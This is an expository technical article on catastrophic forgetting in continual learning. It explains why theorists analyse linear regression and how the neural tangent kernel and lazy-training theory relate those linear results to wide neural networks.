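# Catastrophic forgetting in linear models, and the neural tangent kernel argument for studying it there

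## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why study it in a linear model?

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it learned earlier, quickly and sometimes completely, when it trains on something new. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Because the same weights store everything the network has learned, training on new examples also changes its answers to old ones, and ordinary training does not check the old answers.

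Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. It is a problem in continual learning, where one model is trained on a sequence of tasks without free access to the data of earlier tasks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) give an example in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Engineers want a self-driving car to detect pedestrians in several countries, but they can drive it in only one country at a time. They train the detector in one country until it works well, then ship the car to the next and train it there, and so on. The detector always looks for pedestrians, but the scenery may change from city to forest to desert. By the time it works well in the last country, it may have become worse at detecting pedestrians in the first.

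Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported catastrophic forgetting in 1989, using a network that learned to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums that involve adding one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9), and then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget gradually.

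The forgetting was more severe than expected. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older learning. The same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes their examples, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. But mixing requires keeping the old data and using more compute to train on it again, and companies that want an up-to-date model often retrain the whole network from scratch.

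### A model simple enough to analyse

Most theorems about forgetting concern linear regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. Theorists have concentrated on it because they can solve it, as Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*.

A linear model computes $f(x) = w^\top x$, multiplying each of the $d$ numbers in the input $x$ by its own weight in the list $w$ and adding the results. Here, a task is a set of examples, with one input in each row of a matrix $X$ and the correct output in the matching entry of a list $y$. The squared loss, $\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2$, measures the model's error on a task by summing the squared differences between its outputs and the correct ones. A loss of zero means a perfect fit.

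Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly making the small change to the weights that lowers it fastest. Training "to convergence" means continuing until the loss stops falling.

An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, so many different weight settings fit perfectly. Modern neural networks are usually overparameterized, which is one reason theorists study linear models in the same condition. In a linear model, gradient descent on the squared loss ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, whatever those weights are. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) gives a formula for this endpoint, so theorists can treat training on a whole task as a single update instead of following each gradient step.

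A linear model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Suppose both weights start at zero. Task A has a single example, with input $(1, 0)$ and correct output 1. Task B also has one, with input $(1, 1)$ and correct output 0. Training on A changes only the first weight, because the second input is zero, and ends at $w = (1, 0)$. This model outputs 1 on task B, so gradient descent on B lowers both weights, equally because both inputs are 1, and stops at $w = (0.5, -0.5)$. The model now fits task B perfectly but outputs 0.5 on task A instead of 1.

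The weights $(1, -1)$ would have solved both tasks, and training on the two examples together would have found them. Tasks are jointly realizable when a single setting of the parameters fits all of them exactly, as here. Theorists call the such setting with the smallest sum of squared weights the offline solution, and they use it as the reference point for sequential training. In the example, training on task B causes forgetting because the two inputs overlap. If task B's input had been $(0, 1)$, training on it would not have changed the first weight, and the model would still have solved task A.

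### Two measures of forgetting

Theorists usually measure forgetting by the average loss on all tasks seen so far. After $k$ rounds of training, with $X_t$ and $y_t$ as the data from round $t$ and $w_k$ as the current weights, Evron and colleagues define it in 2022 as

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert X_t w_k - y_t \rVert^2 .$$

In the two-weight example the loss on task A is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the loss on task B is zero, so forgetting after two rounds, the average of the two, is 0.125. The word "forgetting" suggests a change, and *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average increase in loss since the model learned each task. In that paper's setting the model fits every task perfectly when it trains on it, so each loss starts from zero and the increase equals the loss itself. The paper also puts a factor of one half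 in front, so the constants in the two papers differ. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) also averages over the tasks seen, taking half the squared distance from the current weights to each task's set of perfect solutions.

The word "catastrophic" has an exact meaning in this literature. Evron and colleagues consider the worst forgetting that any allowed collection of tasks could produce under a given task order. They call the forgetting catastrophic if this worst case does not shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

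People who run experiments on neural networks mostly train classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories, and they count correct answers. Their usual measure is the drop in accuracy on old tasks since the network learned them. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, set out a common version. Let $a_{l,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$, measured on examples held back from training, after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $l$. Forgetting after task $k$ is then

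$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\Big),$$

the best accuracy the network ever had on each old task minus its accuracy now, averaged over the old tasks. If accuracy on task 1 runs 70%, 80%, 60%, 50% over four rounds, the forgetting of task 1 is 30 points. An older measure compared the final score with the first one and gave 20, which missed the fact that learning task 2 had for a while improved task 1.

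Average accuracy alone is not enough to measure forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second with a model that scores the reverse. Both average 50%, but one has completely forgotten the first task and the other has failed to learn the second.

The average loss measures how far the model's outputs now are from the correct answers on old training data, while the accuracy drop measures how many fewer held-out examples the model classifies correctly than it once did. The loss can therefore rise without any drop in accuracy if the outputs change but the model still picks the same categories. A model that never learned a task well can also have a high loss on it and almost no drop in accuracy.

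Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, object that the theorists' measure of forgetting uses training data, so it does not show how the model would do on new examples of an old task. They add that the measure can never be negative, so it cannot show a later task improving performance on an earlier one. They keep the linear model but measure the change in test error, which can be positive or negative.

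The drop in accuracy, which experimenters use to measure forgetting, can be misleading. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, imagine one network whose accuracy on its first task falls from 100% to 80% and another whose accuracy falls from 40% to 30%. The second network loses fewer percentage points, 10 against 20, but a larger share of what it had learned, 25% against 20%, so they report the relative drop instead. The choice of measure matters most when comparing networks of different sizes, which rarely learn each task equally well.

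### Two defences of the linear model

Two-weight models aren't deployed in practice, and hardly anyone who worries about forgetting in practice is worried about linear regression. Evron and colleagues' 2022 paper gives two separate reasons for studying forgetting in linear models anyway, both in its first footnote.

One reason to study forgetting in a linear model is to understand the simplest case first. The footnote calls the analysis of linear models "necessary" before moving to more complex ones, and the paper's introduction adds that forgetting is not fully understood even in simple models. Goldfarb and Hand similarly argue that the mathematics of trained neural networks is young and that every extra piece of architecture or algorithm makes it harder, so they begin with plain gradient descent on a linear model and vary only the degree of overparameterization. Evron and colleagues (2025)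 list what others have already examined in this setting, including task similarity and the effect of repeating a task. Slow progress on forgetting in neural networks gives the argument some force. Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, still describe a principled theory as largely missing.

This defence is hard to refute because it implies little about neural networks. The two-weight example shows that forgetting does not require a deep or nonlinear model, since two overlapping tasks and ordinary training are enough. But it gives no reason to expect a particular theorem about linear models to hold for an image classifier. Some researchers test this directly. Lin and colleagues derived predictions about task similarity and task order from a linear model, then ran deep networks on real datasets to see whether the same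 patterns appeared. Schliserman and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2022 paper, call the linear work illuminating but add that it "cannot fully account for" the dynamics of modern deep networks.

The footnote's other, much bolder answer is that "any linear regression result can be applied to complex models", such as deep networks, provided those models are in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime, also called the lazy regime, a very wide network (one with many units in each layer) changes so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, had already used the regime to prove guarantees for networks that learn tasks in sequence, including networks trained by ordinary gradient methods.

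Evron and colleagues use the NTK regime to justify one of the main assumptions of their linear analysis, as well as the step from linear models to networks. Their theorems assume that the tasks are jointly realizable, meaning that one parameter setting fits them all. They call this assumption reasonable for "wide neural networks in the NTK regime", which have so many parameters that such a setting plausibly exists.

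Taken as a reason to care about linear theorems when training real networks, the argument contains three claims:

1. Some neural networks train like linear models.
2. Results about linear regression then apply to those networks.
3. The networks people use are of that kind.

Each could fail without the others. For example, a network might stay close to its linear approximation on one task but depart from it when the task changes. A linear model is a good guide to continual learning only if the approximation holds through the whole sequence of tasks.

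Even where a network behaves exactly like its linear model, a theorem about linear models applies only if its assumptions hold for that model's inputs. Those inputs are long lists of numbers that record how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, rather than raw data such as the pixels of an image. Evron and colleagues assume only that the data are bounded and the tasks jointly realizable. Lin and colleagues assume that every input feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution, which is a much stronger assumption to make about numbers computed from a network.

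The third claim is not in the footnote, which covers only models that are in the regime. The claim is empirical, and using a linear theorem to predict forgetting in a working system requires it. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested it on image classifiers of increasing width, measuring how far the weights moved from their starting values and how much accuracy the networks lost.

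## When does a neural network train like a linear model?

A neural network trains like a linear model when it can fit its data by moving its weights so little that each weight's effect on the output stays almost the same. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$, with all the weights collected in one long list $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training. Near $\theta_0$ the output is approximately

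$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as one weight changes. Linearizing the network means replacing it with the right-hand side of this formula. The result is linear in the weights, like $w^\top x$, but has the gradient in place of the input, so theorists call the gradient the tangent features of $x$. These features are usually nonlinear in $x$, so a linearized network can still compute nonlinear functions of its input. For a linear model, the tangent features are the input itself and the formula is exact.

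Almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so the linearized network approximates the real one well at the very start of training. It is less expected for the two to stay close until training stops. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" when this happens.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the network trains on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and gradient descent reduces half the squared loss. Each small step changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Taking the inner product of this change with $\nabla f(x)$ gives the change in the output on any input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training data. For very small steps,

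$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x;\theta_t) = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i;\theta_t)-y_i\big),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_t).$$

The function $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the two-weight example, the kernel between the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is 1, not 0, so training on task B changed the answer to task A.

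This equation holds for any network, but it is hard to solve because the kernel depends on the weights and so changes as they do. In a linearized network the kernel keeps its initial value, and the equation has an exact solution. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ table of initial kernel values between training inputs, and let $f_t(X)$ list the outputs on those inputs at time $t$. Then

$$f_t(X) = y + e^{-\eta K t}\,\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

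The initial error shrinks exponentially, at a speed that depends on its direction. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so some patterns in the data take far longer to learn than others. If every eigenvalue is positive, the network ends with a perfect fit, and its output on any input $x$ ends at

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

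We can therefore compute the trained network's predictions from its initial outputs and the kernel, without training it. Training changes the weights by $\nabla f(X)^\top K^{-1}(y-f_0(X))$, which is the smallest change that makes the linearized network fit the data exactly. Gradient descent in ordinary linear regression also ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point.

### Why width helps

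A network with one hidden layer shows why adding units keeps the tangent features still. Let the input be a single number and let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\phi(w_j x).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units multiplies the input by its weight $w_j$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, and multiplies the result by a second weight $a_j$. All the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A sum of $m$ such random terms typically has size of order $\sqrt m$, so the factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the initial output about the same size at any width.

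Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, work out the derivatives of this network. The tangent feature for $w_j$ is $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}a_j\phi'(w_jx)\,x$, which has size about $1/\sqrt m$. If $m$ is 10,000, each tangent feature is about 0.01. To change the output by 1, gradient descent only has to move each weight by about 0.01 in the direction that helps, because each move changes the output by $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$ and the 10,000 changes add up to 1.

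The second derivative, $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}a_j\phi''(w_jx)\,x^2$, determines how much the tangent features change as the weights move. It is also about 0.01, so moving a weight by 0.01 changes its tangent feature by about 0.0001, which is 1% of the feature's size. The linear approximation is therefore off by about 0.01 when the output changes by 1. With a million units, the features change by 0.1%. The required change in the output stays the same as the network widens, but more weights share it, so each weight moves less and its tangent feature changes by a smaller fraction.

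Jacot and colleagues note that in a very wide network, the activity of each hidden unit hardly changes during training, but the combined change across units is large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning.

### What the theorems assume

Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution and divided the sum entering each unit by the square root of the previous layer's width. A rule for how initial weights, outputs and learning rates scale with width is called a parameterization, and theirs is now known as the NTK parameterization.

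"Neural Tangent Kernel: Convergence and Generalization in Neural Networks" (Jacot et al., 2018) analyzes networks whose hidden layers grow without limit while the number of training examples stays fixed. The random initial weights make the kernel random before training, but as the layers grow it converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel stays at that value over any fixed span of training time. The proof requires that the nonlinear function have a bounded second derivative and that the error added up over the training time stay bounded. The squared loss meets the second condition because the error never grows during training.

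*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) added a convergence rate and removed the limit on training time. Its theorem covers the squared loss, hidden layers of equal width $m$, and inputs of length at most 1. The limiting kernel must have only positive eigenvalues on the training data, and the learning rate must be below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest of those eigenvalues. Then, with probability close to 1, the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearization is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training, and so is the change in the kernel. The theorem assumes a fixed training set, on which the constant depends, so it does not by itself cover a switch to a new task.

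They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, and found that the relative change in the kernel shrank with width faster than the theorem guarantees, closer to $1/m$ than to $1/\sqrt m$. A network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units closely followed its linearization when trained on 256 images. So did a much more realistic network, a wide residual network (a common design for image recognition) with 1,024 channels per layer, trained with the squared loss on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They kept the learning rates small. The gap between a network and its linearization grew with the amount of data, but they could offset this by using wider networks. These results led them to suggest that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the linear regime.

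They predicted the training of finite networks using both the network's own initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel, and the network's own kernel gave better predictions. The initial kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by about $1/\sqrt m$, which is more than it changes during training. A network can therefore train like a linear model with its own features even when it is too narrow to resemble the infinitely wide network. Theorems about linear regression require only this linear behavior, since they hold for any features.

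### Laziness comes from the scale of the output

Chizat and colleagues showed that the scale of the network's output, rather than width itself, causes lazy training. Width matters because the usual parameterizations implicitly change that scale as the network gets wider.

A model with a single weight shows how multiplying the output by a large constant makes training nearly linear. Let $f=\alpha(\theta^2-1)$, with $\theta$ starting at 1, where the output is 0, and a training target of 1. Training ends at $\theta=\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$ the weight ends at 1.414, and the slope $2\alpha\theta$, which is the model's only tangent feature, has grown by 41%. At $\alpha=100$ the weight ends at 1.005 and the slope has grown by 0.5%. The linearized model is $2\alpha(\theta-1)$. For $\alpha=1$ it reaches the target at $\theta=1.5$, where the real model outputs 1.25. For $\alpha=100$ it reaches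 the target at $\theta=1.005$, where the real model outputs 1.0025. With the larger multiplier, a much smaller change in the weight produces the same change in output, so the slope stays nearly constant.

Chizat and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \lVert f(\theta_0)-y\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2 f(\theta_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(\theta_0)\rVert^2}$$

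is much smaller than 1. Here $Df$ is the slope of the outputs with respect to the weights and $D^2f$ is their curvature. Multiplying the model by $\alpha$ multiplies the curvature by $\alpha$ and the squared slope by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$ as long as the initial error does not grow too. In the one-weight example $\kappa$ is $1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.5 in one case and 0.005 in the other. To keep the initial error from growing, they start the model at an output of exactly zero, for example by subtracting its initial output. They then prove that over any fixed training time the scaled model's outputs stay within about $1/\alpha$ of the linearized model's. Nothing in the argument requires the model to be a neural network or to have many weights.

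The criterion explains how width affects training in a network with one hidden layer. If the sum over the $m$ hidden units is multiplied by $s(m)$, then $\kappa$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt m + 1/(m\,s(m))$. With the usual factor of $1/\sqrt m$, both terms approach zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With a factor of $1/m$, the second term stays constant and the weights still move substantially at any width. Larger initial weights also make many networks lazy, because they increase the scale of the output.

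Chizat and colleagues also tested what laziness costs. They trained a network called VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 while raising $\alpha$ in steps from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off, as one would expect if the network had reached its linearization and could get no lazier. They then made the networks seven or eight times wider to give the lazy versions a better chance:

| Model | Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images |
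|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy training | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy training | 56.7% |
| Random features that never train | 84.2% |

The lazy networks fitted even their training images badly, with accuracies of 61% and 55%. The paper attributes this to kernels with some very small eigenvalues, which make parts of the error take extremely long to remove. Slow training therefore explains part of the gap, and the paper mentions a specially designed linearized network that had reached 77.4%. It accepts that very wide networks become lazy under standard initialization, but claims that the networks with good accuracy are far from that limit. This is compatible with the wide residual network that Lee and colleagues matched to its linearization, because a network's width, scale and learning rate determine whether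 it is lazy, and people who want accuracy tend to choose settings that make it less lazy.

### Parameterizations that never become lazy

If the scale determines whether features change during training, then a different scaling rule should let a network of any width keep changing its features. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) introduced such a rule, the maximal update parameterization, or μP. With one hidden layer, it amounts to dividing the sum by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ and multiplying the learning rate by $m$ to compensate. The table gives the typical size of each quantity after one training step, ignoring constants that do not depend on width.

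| | NTK parameterization | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Learning rate | 1 | $m$ |
| Movement of one hidden weight | $1/\sqrt m$ | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Relative change in the tangent features | $1/\sqrt m$ | 1 |

The outputs of both networks learn equally fast. But with 10,000 units, a hidden weight moves by about 0.01 in one network and about 1 in the other, and the difference grows with width.

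Yang and Hu proved that, in the limit of infinite width, a network either changes the features in its last hidden layer or trains by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never does both. Their result covers every parameterization that scales the weights, the initialization and the learning rate by powers of the width, except those in which the numbers blow up or the network's function never changes. The proof applies to fully connected networks with particular smooth activation functions, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimizers, which rescale the update of each weight separately.

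The standard parameterization, PyTorch's default, falls in the kernel regime. Yang and Hu showed that its learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/m$ to keep training stable, and that the features then stop changing as $m$ grows to infinity. They call this "a fatal weakness of the NTK theory" as a model of practical networks, because so much of deep learning's success depends on learned features. In their experiment with Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers to represent each word, the NTK limit gave essentially random representations, while the μP limit separated the names of cities from the names of states.

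The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks, but real networks have finite width. Yang and Hu point out that a finite network under the standard parameterization does learn features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the last hidden layer moved significantly even in heavily overparameterized networks, and argues that a strict division into "lazy" and "feature learning" may be too simple for networks of realistic size. Graldi and colleagues treat laziness as a matter of degree. They divide the network's output by $\gamma_0\sqrt m$ and multiply the learning rate by $\gamma_0^2 m$. A $\gamma_0$ near 0 makes training lazy, and $\gamma_0=1$ gives μP. Since dividing by a small number enlarges the output, $\gamma_0$ corresponds to the inverse of the scale $\alpha$ used by Chizat and colleagues. Adjusting it allows Graldi and colleagues to vary laziness and width independently.

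### Cross-entropy loss and long training

Most image classifiers and language models train with the cross-entropy loss rather than the squared loss, which makes it harder for them to stay lazy. The network gives each category a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct category's probability. With two categories, the loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the correct category's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.0067 at $z=5$ and 0.000045 at $z=10$, but no finite $z$ brings it to zero. The weights therefore keep moving away from their starting values to reduce the loss further, whereas with the squared loss they stop once the outputs match their targets.

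Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that this eventually takes a network out of the lazy regime at every finite width. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its infinite-width limit, its eigenvalues would stay bounded away from zero, and training would push the loss towards zero and the scores towards infinity. The weights would then have to grow without bound, and so would the kernel, which contradicts the assumption that it stayed close to its limit. Therefore, at some point in training, the kernel differs from its limit by at least $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$ however wide the network is, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the $n$ training examples.

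The bound can be tiny, and it applies to infinitely long training. A wide enough network still stays close to its linearization for any fixed training time, but a fixed network moves away from it if trained long enough. In one experiment, the kernel of a network with 500 units per layer drifted steadily over 100,000 passes through a digit-recognition dataset, far more than practitioners normally make. Lee and colleagues had already seen a milder version in 2019 with cross-entropy loss, where the gap between a network and its linearization became much worse late in training if the two had separated early on.

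Plenk and colleagues showed two ways to restore lazy training. The first adds a penalty, $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, on the distance from the initial weights. The second is label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct category slightly below 1 and gives every other category a small positive probability, so that the best scores are finite. Either way, the network stays within about $1/\sqrt m$ of its linearization, up to a logarithmic factor, throughout training. A classifier that trains for a long time with neither remedy has no such guarantee. When they repeated the digit experiment, label smoothing stopped the runaway growth, but the kernel still moved noticeably. A penalty with $\beta=0.01$ kept the kernel almost constant, even in fairly narrow networks.

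Long training can also take a network out of the lazy regime under the squared loss. Chizat and colleagues prove one bound that grows with the square of the number of training steps, although they remove this growth for overparameterized models. Graldi and colleagues found that longer training and reasonably large learning rates both changed the kernel more, and they use this to explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether wide networks forget less.

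The learning rate alone can determine whether a network trains like a linear model. In *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), networks with widths from 128 to 512 stayed near their starting weights at a learning rate of 0.001, and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel changed by at most 22%. A wider network, of width 1,024, reached the edge of the lazy regime at the same learning rate and returned to the lazy regime when the rate was halved. Noise has a similar effect. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), the tangent features of a shallow network turned substantially away from their initial direction when training included random noise.

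### How wide is wide enough?

The error in these theorems typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times the width. The hidden constants are the larger problem. Wenger and colleagues point out that the required width grows quickly with depth, as the sixth power in one result and exponentially in another. Under the sixth-power rule, going from two layers to ten multiplies the required width by more than 15,000. The width must also grow as a power of the number of training examples, which is the fourth power in one theorem about networks with a single hidden layer.

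*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) formally verifies a theorem that guarantees lazy training for networks with one hidden layer, but even on small examples the guarantee holds only above $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ units. No one trains networks that wide. Such theorems show that these widths are sufficient but not that they are necessary, and Lee and colleagues had already observed networks with a few thousand units following their linearizations closely. So the laziness of a given network has to be measured.

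In 2023 Wenger and colleagues measured one ingredient, the stability of the Jacobian, which is the table of tangent features with one row for each training example. They took their threshold from a theorem about natural gradient descent, a training method that converges fast when a network is close enough to linear. Let $J_0$ be the Jacobian before training, and let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training data. The theorem requires

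$$\lVert J_\theta-J_0\rVert \le \frac{C}{3}\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}},\qquad C\le\tfrac12,$$

for all weights $\theta$ within a distance of $\rho = 3\lVert y-f_0(X)\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ of the start. An exactly linear model has $C=0$. Wenger and colleagues drew random weights at distance $\rho$ and checked whether the Jacobian had changed by more than the theorem allows.

None of the networks met the threshold. The most favourable case, which the theorem covers, was a network with one hidden layer and only 16 training examples. Its kernel had safely positive eigenvalues from about 500 units on, but its Jacobian was still too unstable at a width of 10 million. Networks with three and five layers also failed. A wide residual network of depth 10 on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the threshold by many orders of magnitude, and adding training images made the result worse. The shallow network uses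 the ReLU function (zero for negative inputs, unchanged for positive ones). In theory, the change in its Jacobian shrinks only like $m^{-1/6}$ with width $m$, so halving the change takes 64 times the width.

The test is severe, though. By the formula for the end point of linearized training, the weights travel at most $\lVert y-f_0(X)\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. The test examines weights at least three times as far away as a linearized network would ever go, and in random directions instead of the one that training takes. A failure therefore shows only that the theorem's guarantee does not apply, and ordinary training might still stay in the linear regime. Wenger and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to architectures in use at the time and to the NTK parameterization. Since μP changes features more, it would be unlikely to give a better result.

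*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer, a type of image model, on ten training examples over 800 passes through the data. The kernel changed a great deal at first, then settled within 50 to 200 passes and hardly changed afterward. A linearization around the initial weights would not capture the early changes. A linearization around the weights at pass 200 might describe the rest of training well, if the ten examples are representative. However, the kernel may have settled only because the weights had nearly stopped moving.

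## How does a result about linear regression carry over to a wide network?

A network that stays close to its linearization at the initial weights $\theta_0$ throughout a sequence of tasks behaves like a linear regression model. Fitting an example $(x,y)$ then means choosing weights $\theta$ for which $\phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)=y-f(x;\theta_0)$, where $\phi(x)=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ is the vector of tangent features. In this regression, the input is $\phi(x)$, the weights are the change $\theta-\theta_0$, and the label is the difference between $y$ and the untrained network's output.

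| Linear regression | Linearized network |
|---|---|
| Input $x$ | Tangent features $\phi(x)$ |
| Weights $w$, starting at zero | Change in the weights, $\theta-\theta_0$ |
| Correct output $y$ | $y-f(x;\theta_0)$ |
| Number of input features $d$ | Number of parameters $p$ |
| Data matrix $X_t$ of task $t$ | Matrix $\Phi_t$, with the tangent features of one example in each row |
| $X_tX_t^\top$ | Neural tangent kernel $K_{tt}$ on the task's inputs |
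| $R$, the largest singular value of any $X_t$ | Square root of the largest eigenvalue of any $K_{tt}$ |
| Offline solution $w^\star$ | Smallest change in the weights that fits every task |

The change from $d$ to $p$ is large. For example, a network with 1,000 hidden units and one output that reads 784-pixel images of digits has $p = 785{,}000$ parameters, and the linearized network has one weight for each. A linear model on the pixels has only $d = 784$ weights and cannot fit arbitrary labels on more than 784 images. When theorists study overparameterized linear regression as a stand-in for a wide network, they mean the linearized network.

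Training to convergence carries over too. Evron and colleagues write the result of training a linear model on task $t$ as one step to the nearest perfect fit, $w_t=w_{t-1}+X_t^+(y_t-X_tw_{t-1})$, where $X_t^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. Putting tangent features in place of $X_t$ gives

$$\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}=\Phi_t^\top K_{tt}^{-1}\big(y_t-f_{t-1}(X_t)\big),$$

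where $f_{t-1}$ is the network after the previous task. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, use this step for infinitely wide networks. It holds for any architecture that has a kernel regime, including convolutional and residual networks, because the architecture affects only the kernel.

Most networks have several outputs, each with its own tangent features, so an image in a ten-way classifier contributes ten rows to $\Phi$. Karakida and Akaho point out that at infinite width the tangent features of different outputs are orthogonal, so training one output leaves the others unchanged. The theory can therefore treat outputs one at a time, and it predicts no forgetting between tasks that use separate output units.

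Few people train a network until its loss stops falling. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for linear models trained for only a fixed number of gradient steps on each task, and these guarantees carry over to wide networks in the same way.

### Continual learning as repeated kernel regression

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama wrote the whole sequence as one recursive formula in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*. Their Theorem 1 concerns a linearized network trained on tasks $1,\dots,T$ by gradient descent on the squared loss plus a penalty, $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_{t-1}\rVert^2$, on moving away from the weights that the previous task left behind. If the learning rate is below one over the largest eigenvalue of $K_{tt}+\lambda I$, the weights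 converge on every task, and the trained network is

$$f_t(x)=f_{t-1}(x)+K(x,X_t)\,\big(K_{tt}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(y_t-f_{t-1}(X_t)\big).$$

The first term, $f_{t-1}(x)$, is the network's output before the new task. The last factor is the new task's residual, the difference between the correct outputs and the network's current outputs. If the network already solves the task, the residual is zero and nothing changes. Multiplying the residual by the inverse gives one coefficient for each training example. Multiplying these coefficients by $K(x,X_t)$, the row of kernel values between $x$ and those examples, gives the correction at $x$. With $t=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the formula gives the end point of lazy training on a single task. The calculation is the same for each later task, with the previous network in place of the untrained one.

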